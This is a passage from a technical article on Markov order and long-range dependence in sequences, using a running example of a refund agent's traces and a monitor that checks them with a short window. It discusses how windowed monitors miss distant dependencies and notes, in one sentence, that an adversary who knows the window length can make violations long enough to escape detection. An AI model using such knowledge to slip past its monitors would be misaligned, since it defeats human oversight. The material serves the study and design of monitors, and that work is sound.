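James and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. They start with the set of all states the process might be in and track how each possible symbol changes that set. In the even process, a 0 reduces {A, B} to {A}, but a 1 moves the process from A to B or from B to A, so the set remains {A, B}. If an observer can go around such a loop forever without identifying the state, the Markov order is infinite. The test uses the smallest model in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. If that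 model has n states, there are at most 2^n − n − 1 ambiguous sets (those with more than one state), so a process with six states has a Markov order that is either at most 57 or infinite.

Infinite order is the usual case. James and colleagues applied the test to all 1,132,613 models that have six states, two symbols and equally likely transitions, and whose state an observer can identify exactly. The order was infinite in 98 per cent of them. These are possible models rather than a sample of natural behaviour, but the result makes infinite order look like a poor warning sign. Observers of these same models typically identify the state exponentially fast. James and colleagues suggest that the infinite order comes from sequences whose share of all sequences shrinks towards zero as they get longer.

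One can check this directly for the even process. When k is even, a window of k steps contains only 1s with probability 2^(−k/2).

| Window length | Windows that leave the state open | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.008 bit |
| 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00025 bit |
| 40 | about 1 in a million | 0.00000024 bit |

Even an ambiguous window like this adds only about a quarter of a bit of prediction loss. The observer puts the chance of another 1 at two thirds, while the true chance is either one half or one. Past and future share 0.92 bits of information, so the short-memory theorem limits the loss to 0.046 bits per step at a window length of 20. The actual loss is nearly 200 times smaller than that limit.

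Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015), in *The Elusive Present*, measured the information that is shared by the past and the entire future but missing from the window between them. For the even process, they found roughly 0.71^k bits of it for a window of k steps, so each extra step removes a little under 30 per cent of what was left. The factor is close to 1/√2, the factor by which windows containing only 1s become rarer with each extra step.

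In the even process, about one symbol in three is a 0, and every 0 reveals the state, so a 20-step window does well although the process has infinite Markov order. In the refund agent's run, nothing between step 5 and the request reveals the state. With a fixed gap of 900 steps, the Markov order is only 900, but a window of 10, 40 or 500 steps cannot determine the state at any decision.

The good result for the even process holds for sequences that the process produces, but a monitor has to deal with sequences that break the rule, and these may have different statistics. A window can confirm that a block of 1s has an odd length only if it contains the whole block and the 0 on either side. A window of 20 steps can therefore confirm violations only in blocks of up to 18. If a fault produces a block of 21, the monitor will miss it, even if blocks that long are rare in normal operation. An adversary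 who knows the window length can make every violation long enough to go undetected.

### Short windows and small memories

A window is a form of state that is always updated the same way, by adding the newest step and discarding the oldest. With five symbols, a window of 500 steps has 5^500 possible contents and takes about 1,160 bits to store. It still loses the one bit that decides the refund, because it discards steps by age and V is too old. A monitor with two states uses far less memory and keeps that bit.

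A rule can also need many states but only a short window. Suppose each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s must match the one ten steps earlier. A window of ten steps is enough to check this, but any monitor for the rule needs at least 1,024 states, because it must remember all ten symbols to check the next ten. Window length and number of states therefore measure different things, and a rule can be impossible to check by one measure even if it needs little by the other.

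For the even process, a table with one row for each possible window of 20 steps has 28,656 rows and still makes occasional errors. The two-state model's only errors come from the randomness of the process itself. Ara and colleagues conclude from cases like this that researchers should judge a model by its size as well as its predictions. A very simple mechanism may produce behaviour that a large table predicts almost perfectly, and someone who looked only at the prediction score would have no reason to search for that mechanism.

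Someone must decide in advance which events a small memory should record. This is easy for the refund rule, because the company wrote it. But if the agent serves many customers in one run, the monitor needs a bit for each of them, and if a verification lapses when a customer logs out, the monitor must also reset the right bit at the right time. A window needs no such design and keeps recent events of every kind, including those whose importance nobody foresaw. If the company later learns that refunds should also have depended on the customer's country, which the agent recorded at step 3, it can recover the country only from the complete trace, not from the stored bit.

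## How fast the influence of the past fades

In many sequences the influence of an early step fades with distance, and if it fades quickly, even a short window loses little information. Researchers usually measure this by plotting the mutual information between two steps (how many fewer bits it takes to describe one when the other is known) against the distance between them. If the curve falls by a constant fraction with every extra step, the decay is exponential. If it falls by a constant fraction each time the distance doubles, the decay follows a power law and is far slower. The curve measures correlation at a distance, which is not the same as long-range dependency, so a power law is weaker evidence of long memory than linguists and biologists have often taken it to be.

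### Exponential decay in a finite chain

A table M of transition probabilities describes a first-order chain completely. Applying the table once to the present probabilities gives those for the next step, and applying it τ times gives those τ steps ahead. The eigenvalues of M determine how quickly the starting point stops mattering. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of probabilities that the table multiplies by that number at every step and otherwise leaves alone. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the long-run distribution μ. If the chain can get from every state to every other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle, all the other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. The pattern with the second-largest, λ, disappears last, so at long distances

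P(b after τ steps, given a now) ≈ μ_b + λ^τ A_ba,

where the numbers A_ba are constants of the chain.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, substitute this expression into a quantity that is easier to compute than mutual information: the average of P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)), minus 1. This quantity is never smaller than the mutual information (in natural units) and fades at the same rate. For any a, the probabilities of all outcomes b add up to one, so the A_ba add up to zero and the terms proportional to λ^τ cancel, leaving a constant times λ^(2τ). Mutual information therefore fades as the square of the correlation.

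If a light is either red or green and changes colour with probability 0.05 at each step, two readings τ steps apart agree with probability (1 + 0.9^τ)/2. The 0.9 is the second eigenvalue of the light's transition matrix, 1 − 2 × 0.05.

| Distance | Chance that the readings agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 0.71 bit |
| 10 steps | 67.4% | 0.090 bit |
| 50 steps | 50.3% | 0.000019 bit |

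At long distances, each step removes 19 per cent of the remaining influence. An analyst would need roughly 150,000 independent pairs of readings to detect the link between readings 50 steps apart. The slower signal light from the first section, which changes colour once in a thousand steps, has an eigenvalue of 0.998 and takes about 2,600 steps for the influence to fade by the same amount. Both lights have Markov order 1, so the order cannot be inferred from the speed of the decay.

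Lin and Tegmark extend the result to hidden Markov models. Two visible symbols cannot share more information than the hidden states that produced them, and if the hidden chain is finite and mixes, that information fades exponentially with distance. The even process, for example, has infinite Markov order, but its hidden chain has a second eigenvalue of −1/2, so two symbols ten steps apart share less than a millionth of a bit.

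The result fails for chains that don't mix. A light that alternates between red and green has an eigenvalue of −1. If its first colour is random, a single reading determines every later one, and the mutual information stays at one bit forever. Information also persists when a chain consists of separate parts with no transitions between them. The refund agent's verification status is an example during the long stretch of W's. "Verified" leads only to "verified", so the bit is as informative after 900 steps as after one.

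The number of states must also be finite. *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence* (Leighton and Lynn, 2025) lists first-order processes whose correlations do follow power laws, such as a particle diffusing in a suitably shaped energy landscape.

### Power laws in text, music and DNA

Lin and Tegmark measured the curve for 178 million base pairs of a human chromosome, the 5,727 notes of a Bach partita, and large samples of English and French text. Each curve fell roughly as a power law. Not all of the long-range information in the text came from language as such. Most of it seemed to come from poems in the French sample and from markup resembling HTML in the Wikipedia sample.

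Their explanation is that such sequences grow hierarchically, as a sentence is built from phrases and a phrase from words. In the simplest version, one symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and so on. Suppose each symbol is one of two kinds and copies its parent with probability 0.95, which again gives an eigenvalue of 0.9. Two symbols 1,000 places apart typically have a common ancestor about ten generations back, so the path between them through the tree has only about 20 links, and the two symbols share about 0.01 bits of information. In the chain with the same eigenvalue, the path has 1,000 links and the shared information is about 10^−92 bits.

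Each doubling of the distance in the text adds one generation to the tree, and so two links to the path, which multiplies the mutual information by 0.9^4, or about two thirds. Because it falls by a constant fraction with each doubling, the mutual information follows a power law in the distance. It still decays exponentially with the length of the path, but that length grows only as the logarithm of the distance.

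A fixed finite chain that mixes cannot reproduce a power-law curve at all distances. Its own curve is exponential and eventually drops below any power law, however close to 1 its second eigenvalue is. A longer window doesn't remove this limit, because a table of order k is itself a finite chain whose states are the possible windows. A chain with enough states can approximate a power law over the limited range of any dataset, but if the states are windows, the table soon becomes too large to fill.

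Lin and Tegmark also trained an LSTM, a neural network that carries a state from one character to the next, on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. In the text it generated, the mutual information between characters fell with distance roughly as a power law, with a slope similar to Wikipedia's, but distant characters shared too little information. A Markov model based on pairs of characters had about a thousand times as many parameters, yet at distances beyond about five characters, its text contained less than a fifth of the mutual information in the LSTM's.

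A hierarchical tree is enough to produce a power law, but not every power law necessarily comes from one. *Long-range sequential dependencies precede complex syntactic production in language acquisition* examines recordings of English-speaking children and finds exponential decay at short distances and a power law at long ones in the speech sounds of infants aged 6 to 12 months. Infants of that age do not yet produce complex sentences, so adult syntax cannot be the source of this power law.

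### What pairs of steps leave out

The curve compares steps two at a time, which can mislead in either direction. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text whose first token is chosen at random and then repeated throughout. With 1,024 possible tokens, any two positions share 10 bits of information however far apart they are, far more than in real language. Yet a model that sees only the previous token can predict every token after the first perfectly.

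Leighton and Lynn give the opposite case, a process in which each symbol is the exclusive-or of the previous two, with an error one time in ten. As with the two flags in the first section, neither of the previous two symbols on its own is correlated with the next one. The symbol three steps back agrees with the next one 82 per cent of the time, but it doesn't help predict it once the previous two are known.

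Exponential decay doesn't rule out a long memory. Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Tractable Model for Tunable Non-Markovian Dynamics*, study a process that at each step copies an earlier symbol from a randomly chosen distance back. When the chance of looking k steps back falls as 1/k^4 and nine copies in ten are correct, the correlations fall exponentially for about 88 steps before the power law appears. By then they are around a hundred-millionth of their starting size, too small to detect in any realistic recording. But the dependency itself is also tiny. By the paper's approximate formula, the tenth step back contributes only a few billionths of a bit. A more practical danger is a strong link that occurs rarely, like the refund agent's, because the curve averages over all pairs at the same distance and can hide it.

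Chen and colleagues therefore compare whole blocks of text. They split a passage of length L into two adjacent parts and estimate how much information the parts share. To do this, they count the bits that a large language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, needs to encode the second part alone, and subtract the bits it needs when given the first. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, the shared information grew as a power of L over thousands of tokens. When the two parts had unequal lengths, the fitted exponents lay between about 0.6 and 0.83. With an exponent of 0.8, the parts of a passage ten times as long share about six times as much information.

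The measurement relies on the language model's probabilities being close to the true probabilities of English. A model that makes poor use of distant text will underestimate the shared information in long passages, and a smaller LLaMA model and DeepSeek V3 both gave lower figures there. The true exponent is therefore probably higher than the fitted one.

Block growth measures how the information shared by two blocks rises with their length, while two-point decay measures how the information shared by two tokens falls with the distance between them. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of sequences with the same power-law two-point decay. The information shared by blocks grew as a power of their length in one family, as in English, but only as the logarithm in the other. In a text of identical tokens it does not grow, since two long blocks share the same 10 bits as two neighbouring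 tokens.

The short-memory theorem of Sharan and colleagues limits the average loss of a k-step window to I/k bits, where I is the information shared by past and future. If that information grows without end, I is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The loss still shrinks as the window lengthens, but slowly. If the shared information grows smoothly as L^0.8, the average loss falls only as k^−0.2, so halving it takes a window 32 times as long.

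A model's state can pass on no more information about the past than it can hold, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the state must grow at least as fast as the information shared between blocks. A transformer such as GPT-2 meets this condition within its context because it stores something for every earlier token. Mamba does not meet it, because its state has a fixed size. In tests on passages of 4,096 tokens, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted tokens near the beginning about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted later tokens better. Larger Mamba models narrowed the gap, and they may still need less computation to run.

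The condition applies to models that must predict everything in a text, not to a monitor that checks a single rule such as the refund rule.

### Flies, fish and birds

Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior*, analysed 59 fruit flies walking freely in a featureless arena. Earlier work had sorted the video into 123 recurring types of movement, such as grooming a particular body part. Under a Markov model with the measured one-step transition probabilities, a fly's present movement would give almost no information about its movements more than about 30 transitions later. In the recordings, it gave information about movements up to about 1,000 transitions later.

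The 123 types of movement allow over 10,000 possible transitions, about as many as a fly makes in an hour. Alba and colleagues therefore compressed the types into two groups, choosing the grouping that preserved as much information as possible between one movement and the next. One group contained relatively rapid movements, and the other contained walking and idling. Although the procedure considered only neighbouring movements, the two-symbol sequence still had correlations out to about 1,000 transitions, so long correlations can survive a large loss of detail.

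The team then fitted a model in which every moment influences every other, with a strength that falls as the inverse square of the time between them. With a single adjustable number, the model matched the flies' behaviour at a given moment well. However, it used movements from both before and after that moment, so the result does not show how well the past alone predicts the next step.

Leighton and Lynn used recordings of 45 flies, each followed for several days at 100 readings per second, and classified the behaviour as "active" or "inactive". For each k, they calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the next step a predictor removes when its window grows from k − 1 past steps to k. This reduction excludes any correlation that the intervening steps pass on.

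The number of possible windows doubles with each step, so the researchers could measure this saving only up to about 20 steps. To look further back, they divided the recordings into longer time bins and picked one reading at random from each. The longest bins lasted 82 seconds, so twelve of them covered about 16 minutes.

The correlation between two readings fell as a power law of the distance between them, with an exponent of about 0.18, while the exponent for the saving was about 2.3. Doubling the distance therefore lowered the correlation by 12 per cent, the mutual information (roughly proportional to the square of the correlation) by 22 per cent, and the saving by 80 per cent. The flies' behaviour does depend on more than the previous step, but a plot of correlations greatly exaggerates how much a window of moderate length would miss. If the saving follows the same power law beyond the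 measured range, doubling the window removes about 60 per cent of the remaining loss.

The amount of memory also depends on the time step. At 100 readings per second, the flies' behaviour looked almost first-order because a fly rarely starts or stops moving within a hundredth of a second. The dependence on earlier steps was strongest at a lag of about seven seconds.

Work on zebrafish larvae has looked for recurring sequences instead of a decay curve. *A lexical approach for identifying behavioural action sequences* treats a recording of swimming as text without spaces and infers a dictionary of repeated "words", each made up of several short bursts of swimming. It reports organisation over long time scales that a Markov model of single bursts cannot explain. A supplement, *Motifs discovered in exploratory data* (Reddy, Desban and colleagues, 2022), shows the 25 sequences that deviate most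 from such a model's predictions. Rejecting a first-order model is a modest result, though, because a table with a slightly longer window might account for the same sequences.

A sequence can also last a long time without containing many steps. *Hierarchical Compression Reveals Sub-Second to Day-Long Structure in Larval Zebrafish Behavior* reports 46,554 recurring patterns of movement and rest. The longest lasted more than eleven minutes, but no pattern had more than 20 parts. A model that counts each movement or pause as one step could fit any of them into a window of 20 steps, while one that counts each video frame as a step would need thousands of steps for the longest.

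Sainburg, Theilman and colleagues (2019), in *Parallels in the sequential organization of birdsong and human speech*, compared the songs of several bird species with speech in several languages. In both, the mutual information between sounds fell exponentially at short distances and as a power law at longer ones. They interpret this as a mixture of Markovian and hierarchical organisation, whereas many researchers had assumed that animal communication follows only short-range rules. But their evidence for hierarchy is the shape of the mutual information curve, and other processes can produce the same shape.

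### Slow decay without long memory

In a hypothetical study, half of the flies are active at 80 per cent of steps and the other half at 20 per cent. Each step is independent of the others, so no fly has any memory. If an analyst pools the recordings, two readings from the same fly agree 68 per cent of the time and share 0.096 bits of information, whether they are one step apart or a million. Each reading is informative about the other only because it helps to reveal which kind of fly it came from. Twenty readings are enough to identify the kind more than 99 per cent of the time, so even in this case a short window captures nearly all the predictive information.

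Alba and colleagues avoided this error by analysing each fly separately and then averaging the results. But averaging can still distort the shape of the curve. If every fly's correlations decay exponentially but at very different rates, the average can look like a power law over the measured range.

Another safeguard is to subtract the mutual information that remains after shuffling. *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* does this with the songs of individual birds, using a method from Sainburg and colleagues. Shuffling each bird's syllables separately removes their order but preserves the differences between the birds' repertoires. In the example of the two kinds of flies, the shuffled recordings would still have 0.096 bits of mutual information, and subtracting this would correctly leave zero.

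Leighton and Lynn also shuffled each fly's recording and discarded any distance at which the shuffled data still seemed to contain information. Shuffling leaves a fly's average level of activity unchanged, so this check guards against differences in those averages and errors from limited data. It does not guard against drift. If a fly becomes less active over several hours because it is tired or hungry, shuffling destroys that trend along with any real memory, so the comparison cannot separate the two. Alba and colleagues acknowledge that long recordings of one fly run into changes in its behaviour over time, while merging many flies may obscure the differences between them.

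Hidden conditions that come and go are even harder to exclude. In *Unsupervised identification of rat behavioral motifs across timescales*, Shan and Mason (2017) tracked 24 rats in an arena with a trapped rat at its centre. They divided the tracks into segments of between 1 and 120 seconds and sorted the segments into typical movements. A first-order model predicted later movements imperfectly, and its errors were larger for longer segments. Rats planning over minutes could explain this, but location could also contribute. The movement descriptions didn't include location, and the rats used some movements mainly near the centre and others mainly near the edge. A rat that stays near the edge for a while will therefore keep making similar movements, even if it chooses each one only by where it is. Shan and Mason showed that location matters, but not how much of the apparent memory it explains.

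The zebrafish results have the same weakness. The dictionary method is meant for cases where the experimenter does not know what the animal senses, and in one case it was used to study larvae avoiding a noxious chemical. A long sequence of turns may then be a series of reactions to a changing concentration, which would not require the fish to remember its earlier turns.

Alba and colleagues show that their model of fly behaviour, in which distant moments influence one another, can be rewritten exactly as one in which each movement responds only to a fluctuating internal bias. Both versions give every sequence of movements the same probability, so recordings of movements alone cannot distinguish them. The bias must have a long memory, and reproducing the inverse-square law exactly with a hidden Markov model would require effectively infinitely many hidden states.

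When a truncated-history model predicts from movements alone, it loses the same information whether the slow decay comes from a hidden condition, such as hunger, or from a real memory of earlier actions. The difference matters when researchers can measure the hidden condition. If hunger explains the decay, adding a measurement of hunger to every step could make a short window sufficient, whereas a real memory would still require the earlier actions or a stored summary of them.

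## How to test whether the distant past matters

A direct test of whether a short window loses information compares predictions from less history with predictions from more, and checks whether the extra history helps by more than chance would. How quickly a correlation curve falls doesn't settle the question. Analysts usually lengthen the window one step at a time, which works for memories of a few steps but would never find the refund agent's dependency. A differently designed test can find that dependency in about ten runs.

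### Comparing neighbouring orders

Suppose two tables of transition probabilities, one of order k and one of order k + 1, are filled from the same recordings. A table's log-likelihood is the sum, over all steps, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. On the data that filled them, the longer table never has a lower log-likelihood than the shorter one, because the shorter table is a special case of the longer. Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, demonstrated this with random clicks among 26 states. The log-likelihood rose with every increase in order, although the clicks had no memory.

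The gain in log-likelihood therefore has to exceed a threshold that depends on d, the number of extra free parameters. For m symbols, going from order k to order k + 1 adds m^k(m − 1)² parameters. The refund agent has five symbols, so its model has 20 free parameters at order 1 and 100 at order 2, and d is 80. The thresholds below are in natural logarithms, for a recording of n = 10,000 steps.

| Method | Gain needed to prefer the longer table | Order 1 to 2, five symbols |
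|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test at the 5 per cent level | Half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom | 51 |
| Akaike information criterion (AIC) | d | 80 |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | (d/2) × ln n | 368 |

If the extra step is irrelevant, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and the likelihood-ratio test uses this distribution to judge the gain. AIC subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter. BIC uses a penalty per parameter that grows with the length of the recording.

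AIC and BIC can disagree however much data there is. *Non Asymptotic Performance of Some Markov Chains Order Estimators* (2012) credits Katz (1981) with the proof that AIC's probability of choosing too high an order does not shrink to zero as the data grows. BIC finds the right order if the recording is long enough, but Singer and colleagues warn that it does badly on small samples.

Cross-validation avoids an explicit penalty by filling the tables from one part of the data and testing them on the rest. Singer and colleagues left out a tenth of the clicks at a time and recorded how highly each table ranked the page the user chose. If several pages tied, they assigned the worst rank, so a table with many empty rows scored badly. Jiang proves that an ideal predictor's accuracy never falls as its window grows, and stops rising at the Markov order at the latest. An estimated table's accuracy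 eventually falls, however, because its rows have too little data.

### Why the comparison stops early

With 25 symbols, a table of order 5 has about 234 million free parameters, 225 million more than a table of order 4. AIC would favour the larger table only if it raised the log-likelihood by more than 225 million. Even if the extra step made a completely random sequence perfectly predictable, the log-likelihood would rise by only ln 25, or about 3.2, per step, so the recording would need about 70 million steps. A table reaching back 50 steps would need about 2 × 10^71 free parameters.

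Singer and colleagues reached this limit with 10.8 million page visits from a game in which players navigate from one Wikipedia article to another. The data included 360,417 different pages, so even a first-order table had about 130 billion free parameters. Orders 1 and 2 had no advantage over order 0 under AIC or BIC, and cross-validation also favoured order 0. An order-0 model assumes that the next page does not depend on the current one, but players could only follow links on the current page or go back. The researchers suspect that the data were too sparse. When they replaced each page with one of 25 topics, most methods selected order 2 and AIC selected order 3.

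A short history can still be the right choice for prediction. *An EM algorithm for estimation in the Mixture Transition Distribution model* (2008) describes an experiment with 1,000 sequences of 5,000 symbols each, generated by a chain of order 5. Among tables of orders 2 to 6, the order-2 table came closest to the true probabilities because the higher-order tables had too little data per row. Selecting order 2 therefore doesn't show that the third step back is irrelevant.

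In the refund case, more data would not help. Until the window reaches V, each increase in order only adds another W before the Q and barely raises the log-likelihood, so the comparison stops at the first step, from order 1 to order 2. An analyst who jumped straight to order 1,000 could find the link in these artificially uniform runs, but in varied ordinary work almost every window of that length would occur only once.

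The dependency is also harder to detect because it is rare. Capturing it raises the log-likelihood by one bit per run, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. Even if V came so late that an order-2 table captured the whole dependency, it would take about 116 runs for this gain to outweigh AIC's penalty for the table's 80 extra parameters.

### Simulated agent traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, a program that fits a first-order chain to the traces of AI agents and then tests the fit in two ways. It groups steps into states such as planning, tool calls and retries, and adds two final states for success and failure. The first test, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts. The second uses AIC to compare the first-order chain with a second-order one.

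The researchers tried both checks on 15 sets of traces simulated from a second-order chain. AIC rejected the first-order model for all 15 sets, while the test on completion times rejected it for none. A completion time reduces a whole run to one number, and a first-order chain can reproduce the distribution of that number while getting the sequence of steps wrong. On 30 sets from a true first-order chain, the two checks together accepted the model every time, so AIC does not reject every model it is given.

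The researchers ran further checks on traces from chains they had fitted or constructed themselves. In one check, they built chains from public summaries of how seven agent frameworks fail and sampled 500 traces from each. The program accepted all seven. As they point out, this shows that the program is consistent with itself, not that real agents are Markovian.

The AIC check also goes no further than order 2. If refund requests arrived at random times, the refund agent's traces would probably pass both checks, because verification affects neither the length of a run nor the statistics of any three neighbouring steps.

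### Longer histories with fewer parameters

Variable-order models, such as Galata and colleagues' model of exercise movements, arrange contexts in a tree in which each branch adds an older step. Prediction by partial matching, a method from data compression, stores counts for contexts of many lengths. It predicts from the longest context that has occurred before, and uses shorter ones for symbols that have never followed that context.

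Both methods assume that the steps between the distant event and the present recur in nearly the same form. In the refund case, a tree that grows from short contexts to long ones stops at Q, because adding one W or a hundred does not change the prediction. The analyst could grow the tree to full depth and then prune it, but if the gap between V and Q can have 100 different lengths, 200 runs contain only about one verified run for each length. If the work between V and Q also varied, each context would be even rarer.

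The additive mixture transition distribution model can go further back. If x1 is the latest symbol, x2 the one before it, and so on, the probability that the next symbol is i equals

λ1 q(i | x1) + λ2 q(i | x2) + … + λk q(i | xk).

The weights λ add up to 1, and all distances share the same table q. For 25 symbols and 50 past steps, the model has 649 free parameters, 600 for the table and 49 for the weights. A version with a separate table for each distance has at most about 28,800.

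An additive model's smaller number of parameters can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. An eight-day additive model narrowly had the best BIC for the record of epileptic seizures, but Berchtold and Raftery found that the best full table had order 1. *An EM algorithm for estimation in the Mixture Transition Distribution model* reports that, for bacterial DNA with between 1.5 and 5 million letters, full tables had the better BIC below order 4 and additive models had it above order 5.

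The additive form assumes that each past step has its effect at a fixed distance, regardless of the other steps. The refund rule violates both assumptions. Verification should make a refund more likely only directly after a request, but an additive model raises the probability even without a request. If the gap can have any length up to 1,000 steps, the model must also divide its weight among 1,000 distances. With equal weights, V can change the probability of a refund by at most 0.001.

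### Testing one distance at a time

Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2013), in *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information*, test each distance separately. For distance m, they estimate how much information a step provides about the step m places later, given all the steps in between. They then shuffle the sequence 1,000 times and check whether the original estimate exceeds nearly all the estimates from the shuffled sequences. They increase m from 1 until the result is no longer significant, and take the last significant distance as the chain's order.

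The comparison is necessary because limited data produce a positive estimate even when the true value is zero. For K symbols and N steps, this bias is approximately

K^(m−1)(K − 1)² / 2N,

in natural units. Like the number of parameters, it grows exponentially with distance.

In simulations with two symbols and 500 steps, the method identified an order of 7 in 73 of 100 sequences, while AIC did so in 2 and BIC in none. The comparison may be unfair to AIC and BIC because the formulas printed in the paper multiply the penalty on extra parameters by the number of symbols, which would make the selected orders too low.

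With four symbols and 6,000 steps, the new method found order 5 in all 100 sequences but order 6 in only five. The bias formula may explain the difference, since the expected bias rises from about 0.28 bit at order 5 to 1.1 bits at order 6, when the largest possible value is 2 bits.

An estimate from this method is therefore better read as a lower limit. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis applied it to plant DNA, with the four letters grouped into two classes. With 10,000 letters, they estimated order 3 for genes and order 6 for the regions between genes. With 100,000 letters, the estimates rose to 9 and 12.

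Some forms of dependency can also make the procedure stop too soon. In Leighton and Lynn's exclusive-or process, the previous symbol alone provides no information about the next, so a test that stops at the first insignificant distance will usually give order 0 and miss the 0.53 bit at distance 2. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis suggest continuing past one or more insignificant distances, but for an exclusive-or of ten consecutive steps the analyst would have to continue past nine.

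To check whether a particular window is long enough, an analyst can use a simpler test that holds constant only the steps inside the window, instead of everything between the distant step and the present. In the refund runs, given that the last step was Q, the symbol at step 5 provides one bit of information about the answer.

That success depends on counting from the start of the run. If the analyst counts backwards from the request, and the gap is equally likely to be any of 100 lengths, V appears at any given distance in only 1% of verified runs. Each distance then provides about 0.005 bit of information, and detecting such a small amount would take far more runs.

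### Shuffled and simulated controls

A shuffled control is informative only if the shuffling removes the dependency in question and leaves everything else in place. Randomly shuffling all steps in the refund traces would separate refunds from requests. A test could then find a large difference between real and shuffled runs because refunds normally follow requests, a pattern that a model with a one-step window can detect.

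Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis found that, beyond the true order, the value for the real sequence often fell at the low end of the shuffled values. They attribute this to the absence of any dependence in the shuffled sequences. Sequences simulated from a fitted chain of order m − 1 would be a better control for distance m, because they keep the shorter dependencies. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis mention this option but note that it is harder to carry out and adds to an already heavy computation.

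If real sequences differ from those simulated from a fitted order-10 chain, the chain is wrong, but long memory is only one possible reason. Drift in behaviour or a mixture of different agents would also produce a difference.

For the refund case, the simplest control is to shuffle the outcomes among the runs and leave everything else in each run unchanged. This preserves the patterns before the request and removes any link between verification and refund. It assumes the runs are interchangeable. If a software update made both verification and refunds more common, the two would be linked across the whole collection even if neither affected the other. Shuffling outcomes only among runs of the same software version removes that problem.

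### Particular transitions and particular runs

An average over a whole recording can hide a dependency that matters in only one situation. Zhao, Makarov and Godec (2025), in *Towards Markov-State Holography*, therefore examine one transition at a time. They calculate the probability that state j is followed by state i separately for every history of length k, then plot a histogram of these probabilities, weighted by how common each history is. If the history is irrelevant, the histogram has a single bar. Several bars mean that i follows j more often after some histories than after others. The histogram stops changing once k is at least as long as the memory.

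The method assumes that the observed sequence comes from a Markov process with a finite number of hidden states. Zhao and colleagues prove that the histograms converge exponentially fast if at least one observed symbol corresponds to a single hidden state. With limited data, however, the bars spread even when there is no memory. If a history occurs only twice, for example, the probability estimated from it can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. This problem gets worse as the analyst looks further back, because the number of possible histories grows with k.

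Zhao and colleagues record only changes of state, not how long each state lasts. This suits the refund agent because it reduces 900 consecutive W's to one. With a history of one step before Q, the histogram for the transition from Q to R has a single bar at one half. With two steps, and a mark at the start of each run, it has bars at 0 and 1. If ordinary work alternated between searches and messages, recording only changes of state would not shorten the sequence, and the advantage would disappear.

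How far back the past matters can differ between runs. Schouten, Bueno and colleagues (2021), in *Mining sequences with exceptional transition behaviour of varying order*, search for groups of sequences, defined by recorded attributes, whose transitions differ from those in the dataset as a whole. Their example is a study of 126 adults with type 2 diabetes, whose blood glucose was recorded every 15 minutes for two weeks. A second-order chain fitted the whole dataset best, but a first-order chain fitted the group that stood out most, which was patients with good long-term glucose control, a body mass index within a certain range and no more than 20 years of diabetes.

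In simulations with 100 sequences, about a quarter of which belonged to an unusual group, the method reliably ranked that group first if the sequences had at least 50 steps. It identified the order less reliably. With ten symbols and 200 steps, AIC detected second-order groups but missed third-order ones, and BIC missed both.

The method can find only groups that the attributes describe. If the refund agent's records include "customer verified" as an attribute, the verified runs will stand out because every request in them leads to a refund. If the records include only the customer's age and country, the search will fail unless one of these is related to verification. The scores also need a control, because when a group and the full dataset have the same order, the penalties cancel and even a random group scores zero or more. An analyst can shuffle the attributes among the sequences to see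 how high scores rise by chance.

### Searching for the refund rule

A test can skip the intervening steps. An analyst who suspects that V matters can sort the runs by whether it occurred, and one with no suspicion can do the same for each symbol in turn. Each test compares only two groups, regardless of the length of the gap or the content of the ordinary work.

The more candidates the analyst tests, the more runs are needed. A result that chance would produce one time in twenty may count as evidence if the analyst tests only one candidate, but with 25 candidates chance will probably produce at least one such result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. The table below applies it to runs of 900 steps with 25 symbols, where refunds and refusals are equally common and the true rule has no exceptions.

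| Candidate rules | Number of candidates | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A certain symbol has ever occurred | 25 | 9 |
| A certain symbol occurred at a certain step | 22,500 | 19 |
| Exactly one of two such events occurred | about 253 million | 33 |
| An odd number of ten chosen flags are set, with one flag per step | about 9 × 10^22 | 81 |

The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a broad search needs little data when the rule is strict. It needs more when the rule has exceptions. If verified customers received refunds 90 per cent of the time and unverified ones 60 per cent, an analyst who tested only V would need about 65 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Correcting for 22,500 candidates would raise that to about 250.

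Bonferroni's threshold is stricter than necessary when many candidates overlap, as "V at step 5" and "V at any step" do. The analyst can instead shuffle the outcomes among the runs, record the strongest link that any candidate shows, and repeat this a thousand times. A link in the original data is convincing if it is stronger than 95 per cent of those maxima. Order tests also need a correction because, as Singer and colleagues note, comparing many pairs of orders makes a false positive more likely. They left that correction to later work.

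In the last row of the table, the obstacle is computation. Suppose the agent approves a refund exactly when an odd number of ten flags, scattered over the run, are set. Knowing any nine of these flags leaves the odds of approval even, so tests of single flags, pairs or even groups of nine find nothing. Eighty-one runs contain enough evidence to identify the right ten, but a direct search would have to try about 10^23 sets. Linear algebra avoids that search only if the rule has no exceptions, since otherwise the problem is learning parity with noise. But if all ten flags are uses of the same command T, the analyst can test whether T has occurred an odd number of times. This adds only 25 candidates to the list, one for each symbol.

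An analyst may also find a promising candidate by reading traces, and then nobody can count the alternatives the analyst rejected without recording them. Forming hypotheses from one half of the runs and testing them on the other half fixes this.

### Choosing the symbols

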